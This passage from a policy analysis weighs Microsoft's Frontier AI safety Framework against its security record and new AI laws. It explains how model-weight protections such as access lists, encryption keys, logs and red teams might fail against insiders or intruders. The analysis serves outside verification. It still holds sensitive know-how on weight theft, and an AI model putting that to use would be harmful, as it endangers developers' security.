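By the earlier estimate, MAI-Thinking-1 may be too small for any of the three laws, but MAI-Base-2 may be large enough for at least one. It trained for 38 days, or 3.3 million seconds, on 16,000 chips that can each perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in a common training format. At full speed, that is 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Large training runs rarely get more than about half the rated speed, and a third is a reasonable guess, which would give roughly 4 × 10^25.

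On that guess, MAI-Base-2 is well above the European threshold but below the American ones. If the reported figure counts modules that contain two chips each, the total doubles and is very close to 10^26. California also counts the operations used in later training, so the finished model could exceed the threshold even if the base model did not. Outsiders can't determine whether it does, and neither American law requires Microsoft to publish the exact number. Microsoft says it tests any model that the laws cover, so it must have worked out whether they cover this one.

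### Enforcement so far

The public record shows no action against Microsoft under any of the three laws, and no outside audit of who can access its model weights. It is early to expect either, since New York's law isn't yet in force and the Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026.

The Commission has the best tools for checking Microsoft's statements. It can require a developer to hand over documents, and if those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that supplies incorrect or misleading information in reply to such a request can be fined. The AI Office could therefore ask Microsoft for its latest six-monthly audit of access permissions. Unlike the checks described earlier in this section, this would directly test Microsoft's claims about access, though the public might never see the answer.

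### What the threat of a fine adds to a statement

California prohibits a large developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it follows its framework, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. This rule changes how much a reader can learn from a sentence like "Model weights are encrypted" in Microsoft's Framework.

Suppose that half of all developers encrypt their weights, and nine in ten of those say publicly that they do. If there is no penalty for claiming this falsely, perhaps nine in ten of the others make the same claim, and a reader who sees it should still put the odds at 50%. Now suppose that the threat of a penalty deters most of the others, so that only three in ten still make the claim. A reader who sees the same claim should then be 75% confident that the developer encrypts its weights.

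The size of this effect depends on the penalty and the chance of getting caught. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than Microsoft took in every two minutes in its 2025 fiscal year, when its revenue was about $282 billion. A European fine could exceed $8 billion, but the European rule on misleading information applies to what a company tells the Commission, not to everything it publishes.

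The indirect effects in California probably matter more than the fine. Lawyers are likely to ask engineers for proof before approving a sentence that the state could challenge. If the attorney general sued, the case could make internal emails public. The law also protects some employees who report a statement they know is false.

Voluntary statements also carry legal risk. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false claims. In 2024 a federal judge allowed part of the Securities and Exchange Commission's fraud case against the software company SolarWinds to go ahead because of a page on its website that described its access controls and password rules. He threw out the claims based on vaguer boasts about security in its press releases and blog posts. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

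The SolarWinds ruling also shows the drawback of punishing false statements. A company can avoid the penalty by writing something too vague to be false. The Framework's promise of "robust baseline security protection", for example, would be very hard to prove false in court.

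## How far the security record bears on the protection of AI models

No outside check has yet produced a public finding about who can copy Microsoft's model weights. Anyone who wants to judge the Framework therefore has to reason from what outsiders do know, which is mostly about email and logins. The reasoning goes like this:

- The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.
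- A company's culture affects all its teams, including those that build AI models.
- The models depend on the same login systems and staff as the rest of the company.
- Readers should therefore trust the Framework's statements about access less than they would trust the same statements from a company with a better record.

Someone defending Microsoft could challenge each step. Even if all of them hold, "less" could mean a great deal less or hardly any.

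### Changes since 2023

The events date from 2021 to 2023, and Microsoft says it has since fixed the way it stores and rotates signing keys. If that is true, nobody could repeat the 2023 intrusion in the same way.

The improvements address the specific failure well, but the finding about culture less well. Protecting signing keys is the Secure Future Initiative (SFI) objective closest to what went wrong. In November 2025, more than two years after it discovered the theft, Microsoft rated its work on that objective as "significant progress" in its online documentation. It was also still using the digital escorts in July 2025, when journalists wrote about them. Practical 365 wrote that it was "difficult to say from the outside" whether SFI was working, which still seems right. The improvements justify discounting Microsoft's claims less than a reader would have in 2024, but still discounting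 them somewhat.

Microsoft had not yet shown any MAI models when the Board examined it, but OpenAI was already using its data centres for frontier AI. In October 2023 Microsoft told the British government that OpenAI was developing new frontier models on Azure supercomputers, as part of a collaboration that began in 2019. Microsoft's machines therefore probably held some of the world's most valuable model weights while Storm-0558 was reading email. Nobody has reported that the group took any. The Board believes that the group prioritised valuable and time-sensitive information, such as the mail of officials preparing a trip to Beijing. If the group never tried to take the weights, the absence of a reported theft is little evidence of how well Microsoft protected them.

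### Whether one culture covers the model teams

The Board looked mainly at the people who run Microsoft's login systems, while Microsoft's best models come from a division that is mostly newer than the Board's review. Suleyman joined in March 2024, the month the Board finished its report. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI then barred it from pursuing its own research into artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) and capped the size of the models it could train. Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team on 6 November 2025, after those limits ended. The team released its reasoning model seven months later, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026).

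A new team has advantages. Much of the security trouble in 2023 came from a consumer login system more than 20 years old, which engineers had put off rebuilding. Suleyman's division doesn't have to maintain 20-year-old training software, and it could have set strict access rules from the start.

But Microsoft treats its security culture as company-wide. Its page about the November 2025 progress report quotes Vasu Jakkal, a vice president in its security business, as saying that security is now a core priority for "every single employee". Microsoft can't easily take credit for improvement across the company and also ask readers to treat the model teams as a separate case.

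The one well-documented lapse by Microsoft's AI researchers, the storage link that exposed 38 terabytes of data, also doesn't suggest that researchers are more careful than other staff. They may be less careful, because they routinely share large files. But the lapse involved different people, who were working in 2020 on models they meant to give away.

The Board's findings are therefore weak evidence about security practices in Suleyman's division. His aim of reaching the state of the art by 2027 creates the sort of commercial pressure that worried the Board, but outsiders don't know how the division has responded to it.

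### Shared systems and separate environments

Even without the claim about culture, the security record may bear on the protection of AI models, because a careful team is exposed if it relies on a login system that someone else runs badly. In its 2023 statement, Microsoft described its long-standing cybersecurity work as "integrated with" its protection of AI systems, including model weights. The central teams it listed include one that secures the identity platform and another that monitors both the corporate network and the cloud that customers use.

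Microsoft meant this as reassurance, and to some extent it is, because a small AI company could not afford its own round-the-clock operations centre. But a company that relies on Microsoft's defences is also exposed when they fail. The stolen key could have opened Microsoft applications other than email, and it is not publicly known whether any store of model weights was among them. That key no longer works, but the flaw that Dirk-jan Mollema found in Entra in 2025 could also have opened a great many customers' systems at once.

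Microsoft's best reply would be that its model teams work in separate environments, with their own accounts and networks. It has published several statements that come near this:

- In the Framework, Microsoft describes protection at every layer of its infrastructure. It doesn't say whether the clusters that train its models have their own network or login system. The nearest measure is the limit on bandwidth, which it expects to require only for critical models.
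- In 2023 Microsoft said that it used strong access controls and "simulated attack path analysis" in its AI environments. This kind of analysis maps how an intruder could move from one system to the next, so it would test isolation if isolation existed.
- In its guide to SFI, Microsoft sets the aim of isolating its tenants, environments and systems from each other, with "no implicit trust between them". It wants explicit approval and a log entry when one tenant gets access to another.
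- On the programme's main page, Microsoft applies this aim to "all Microsoft tenants and production environments". A training cluster presumably sits in some tenant, so the aim would cover it even if Microsoft doesn't count the cluster as production.
- Computer Weekly, describing the first SFI report, mentions a new system for setting up tenants for testing and experiments, with secure default settings and strict limits on how long they last. Model researchers may use it, or it may be for ordinary software testers.
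- Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* offers "enterprise-grade security and compliance through Microsoft Foundry". Foundry is where customers use the finished model, so this is about a later stage.

Taken together, these are aims that would isolate the training environments if Microsoft applied them there. Microsoft has not said publicly that it has.

Such a statement would help but would not settle the matter. The Board noted that Microsoft had already separated its corporate and production environments before 2023 and had still protected the signing key poorly. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is that the key left an isolated environment by mistake.

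A model's weights are harder to keep in one place than a signing key. A signing key can always stay inside one device, which signs whatever the login system sends it. Microsoft has to copy the weights to every data centre that serves the model to customers, and perhaps to partners who license them. Each copy needs a guarded route out of the training environment.

### A spy is not a dishonest employee

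Storm-0558 was an outside attacker, whereas the Framework also promises protection against insiders. The Board described no inquiry of its own into malicious insiders, so its report gives no reason to think that Microsoft is either good or bad at catching dishonest staff.

The 2021 intrusion is also relevant to how well Microsoft detects insider threats, because Storm-0558 used a Microsoft engineer's identity for about four months. The engineer worked on networking, but the group went through documents about identity systems. A programme for detecting insiders ought to notice when an engineer suddenly starts reading another department's confidential documents. The Board doesn't explain how that access ended, so somebody may have noticed. If so, Microsoft did not connect the access with the signing key until two years later.

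The security record includes one case relevant to insider threats, in which an outsider behaved as a bad employee might. It offers no evidence about the harder case of a researcher who copies files he uses every day.

### The attackers named in the high tier

Microsoft's high-tier promise covers attacks by cybercrime groups and insiders but not by state spies such as Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard, so strictly speaking neither group's intrusion shows that Microsoft would break it. Microsoft's defenders could add that the FBI and CISA judged Storm-0558 highly sophisticated, especially in its knowledge of login systems.

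Anyone who makes this defence concedes that a foreign intelligence service may be able to steal a model dangerous enough to score high. Such services have the money to run a stolen model and obvious reasons to want one.

The argument is also less convincing given how the groups got in. They guessed passwords and reused stolen tokens, which ordinary criminals also do. Microsoft told the Board that Storm-0558 had run more sophisticated covert networks before 2023, and that it believed an earlier disruption had forced the group onto simpler equipment that was easier to identify. Forging the tokens took rare knowledge, but a competent criminal group could have taken the first step into the company in each case.

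### Where a discount belongs

The argument from email to models still holds after these objections, but it supports a narrower conclusion. In most of the known cases, Microsoft had a control, such as the signing key's retirement date, that stopped working, and no one acted on it.

Microsoft's security record gives little reason to doubt that the company encrypts its weights or keeps an access list, but more reason to doubt that the list is short, that the encryption covers every copy, or that Microsoft would notice if either safeguard had failed. The record is mainly a reason to discount claims that depend on upkeep and detection.

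### Restricted access and the compromised account

When someone opens a protected file, the storage system checks whether their account is on the access list, but it cannot verify who is using the account. An intruder who has taken over a researcher's account can therefore open any model weights that the researcher can.

Keeping the list up to date doesn't help here, because this researcher belongs on it. Microsoft also promises "strong perimeter and access controls". But in 2021, Microsoft itself gave the engineer from Affirmed Networks the credentials that let the group past the perimeter.

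Shortening the list of accounts with access lowers the risk. If each account independently had a 1% chance of being hijacked in a given year, a rate invented for this example, an intruder would have about a 33% chance of getting at least one account from a list of 40 and about a 98% chance from a list of 400. The exception for whole teams is therefore the Framework's weakest wording on the subject.

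The just-in-time access that Microsoft described to the OECD might also help. An intruder who arrives when the researcher's access has lapsed must request it again in the researcher's name. If software approves every request from someone on the list, this delays the intruder by only a few seconds. If a colleague has to approve the request and calls the researcher to ask what it is for, the intruder will probably be discovered. Microsoft hasn't said which process it uses.

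Programs need access to a model as well, because a server can't run a model it can't read. A company might limit access to 40 people and still have several hundred program accounts that can read the model. Midnight Blizzard reached Microsoft's email through a program with too much access. Microsoft mentions only teams of people in its passage on restricted access.

### An example of encrypted weights

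Microsoft says in the Framework, without qualification, that it encrypts model weights. It hasn't published how, but a typical design works as follows:

1. Microsoft stores the weights as an encrypted file. For MAI-Thinking-1 it would be about a terabyte. A much smaller secret, the data key, unlocks it. With a common method called AES-256, the data key is 32 bytes long, about as much as a short line of text.
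2. A master key in a hardware security module locks the data key.
3. A server that needs the model proves its identity and asks the module to unlock the data key.
4. The server uses the data key to unscramble the file and loads the weights into its processors' memory.
5. The model answers questions. The weights stay readable in memory the whole time.

A thief who copies only the encrypted one-terabyte model file cannot read it without the 32-byte decryption key. The model's protection therefore depends on who is allowed to request that key.

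Suppose that 500 accounts can read the encrypted file, that 60 of them can also have the data key unlocked, and that another 15 belong to administrators who can give themselves that right. Encryption has then reduced the number of accounts that could expose the file's contents from 500 to 75. But if Microsoft had let all 500 accounts use the key, so that researchers didn't have to request access, encryption would not have reduced the number at all. The Framework's sentence would be true in both cases.

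In its July 2026 summary, Microsoft describes the Azure Integrated HSM, a module that protects keys for "cloud and AI workloads". Microsoft says that it has published some of the module's software components, which outsiders can inspect. A module like this stops a thief from carrying the master key away, but an intruder who controls an authorised account can still use it to unlock what the key protects.

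The last two steps leave another opening, because someone who can read the server's memory doesn't need a key. An engineer investigating a fault might have this access, and so might anyone who gets hold of a crash dump. Confidential computing would narrow this opening, but Microsoft hasn't said whether it uses confidential computing for model weights.

### Which logs would reveal an insider

To catch a researcher who copies a model, Microsoft would need records from several places:

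- the login system, which records who signed in and from which device;
- the storage system, which can record each account that reads the file;
- the key system, which can record each request to unlock the weights;
- the training cluster, which records the programs that each person runs;
- the network, where monitors can record how much data leaves and where it goes.

The Framework doesn't say which of these records Microsoft keeps for model weights. Storage records are the least certain, because Azure creates some of them only if the owner has turned on logging, as in the case of the exposed link.

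Even complete records may not distinguish theft from normal work. If a researcher who opens the weights for 30 experiments a week copies them during one more, the storage and key records for that run look much like the others. Network records are the most likely to differ, depending on where she sends the copy. A transfer of 2.8 terabytes, roughly the size of MAI-Base-2 at one byte per parameter, would stand out on an office connection but could go unnoticed in a training cluster's traffic.

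Microsoft also has many copies to protect. Developers usually save a model at intervals during training so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. If Microsoft saved MAI-Base-2 every three hours during its 38 days of pre-training, it made 304 copies. It would delete most of them, but the last few are worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished base model.

Microsoft reported that any interaction with its signing-key systems triggers an alert, which works because people rarely need to use those systems. The same rule would trigger constant alerts for model weights, which people use far more often. The State Department's method of flagging unusual programs would suit weights better. It should catch many intruders and careless employees, but it would be weaker against a researcher who uses the usual program to make an extra copy.

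The Framework exempts security teams, as well as researchers, from Microsoft's limit on access to weights. If the people who read the logs belong to those security teams, some of them may be able to copy the weights and also see which actions would set off an alarm. Companies can solve this by having a separate group monitor the log readers, but Microsoft hasn't said whether it does.

Email customers could detect intrusions that Microsoft had missed, as the State Department did. The Board recommended that cloud companies give customers a log of all access to their data, including access by the cloud company itself. When Microsoft trains a model, it is its own customer, so no outside customer has such a log. If the model's weights were stolen, the public would depend on Microsoft to notice and report the theft.

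According to the Board, Microsoft put off contacting CISA in 2023 until it could confirm more details, and was reluctant to share data until it was more certain. CISA contacted Microsoft first. Wanting to be sure is understandable, but someone who has stolen a model's weights can use the delay to move them. Under the European Code, Microsoft now has five days to report.

### Who sees the red team's results

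A red team's failed attempt to steal the weights is the best evidence on Microsoft's list, because it tests all the other controls together. How useful that evidence is to an outsider depends on who learns the result.

Microsoft says it discloses, where applicable, how far outsiders took part in tests of what a model can do. It makes no such promise for testers' attempts to steal the weights. It promises customers documentation summarizing its "safety and security mitigations", but the summary would list the controls and might leave out whether testers got past them. The executives who approve a release may see the red team's report, although the Framework doesn't require it.

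Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* says that the company's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, and that the company has formed an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents. The examples given with the first figure are about preventing harmful images and about prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. These are tests of what models do when people use them. The figure doesn't show how many of the operations, if any, were attempts to take a model's weights.

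In 2023 Microsoft described this team as independent of the groups that build its models and products. Independence makes a team freer to report bad news, but the team can still report it to only a few people.

Microsoft could make a useful disclosure by working through the possible routes to its model weights, as it worked through 46 hypotheses about the stolen key, and publishing how many routes it examined and how many it closed. Outsiders know about those hypotheses only because the Board had the standing to ask about them and published the answer.

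### Illustration: a statement and a test

The difference between a company's statement and an outside test can be put into numbers. All of those below are invented.

Suppose that a reader thinks it equally likely that a control works or doesn't. Microsoft then publishes a policy that says it has the control. A company whose control works would publish that sentence 95% of the time. A company whose control doesn't work would still publish it 80% of the time, because policies describe intentions and because staff may not know that the control has failed. The reader's new belief is

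0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 54%.

The statement changes the reader's estimate by four percentage points. Penalties for false statements would lower the 80% and make the statement stronger evidence, but they do little about failures the company hasn't noticed.

Now suppose instead that an independent tester attacks the control. Working controls pass 90% of the time and broken ones 20% of the time. After a pass, the reader's belief is

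0.5 × 0.90 ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 82%.

Passing an easy test is weak evidence that a control works. If 70% of broken controls would pass, a pass raises belief only to about 56%, which is hardly better than the policy. Certification with a narrow scope may be this easy to pass.

On these numbers, the sentence's absence would also be informative: if nearly every company publishes it, a reader who finds it missing should lower their estimate from 50% to 20%. This is relevant to the Framework's lack of a two-person rule for weights, but some caution is needed, because Microsoft also left least privilege out of the Framework though it described that control to the OECD.

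The security record affects the probability a reader starts with. A reader who thinks the record justifies starting at 35% would be at 39% after the policy and at about 71% after the independent test. Readers who disagree about how much the email intrusion should count against Microsoft can therefore still agree that they would learn more from a test than from another policy.

### The evidence for each claim

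| Claim in the Framework | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Missing proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft restricts access to the weights | It reports cuts in staff access under SFI, and the European Code commits it to regular audits of permissions | AI researchers opened a whole storage account to the public; an intruder used an engineer's account for months; the wording exempts whole teams | The number of people and programs that can copy the weights, and the latest audit |
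| Microsoft encrypts the weights | It has said so since 2023, and the control is routine | Nothing suggests that the claim is false, but it leaves out who can use the key | Who can unlock the weights, and whether Microsoft shields them in memory |
| Its measures protect against insider threats | It names an Insider Threat Team and says that it monitors its AI environments | The logs that might have explained the key theft are gone; escorts could not judge the commands that they typed | The result of a test in which an authorised employee tries to copy the weights, and how long detection took |
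| Its measures protect against most cybercrime groups | It reports nearly complete use of phishing-resistant login, and nobody has reported a theft of its weights | Midnight Blizzard got in by guessing a password | An outside assessment against a named RAND level |
| Red teams try to steal the weights | Its AI Red Team is active, and Microsoft told the OECD that the team's operations assume insider access | The examples it publishes concern how models behave, and outside testers are optional | The number of attempts on the weights, who made them and how many succeeded |
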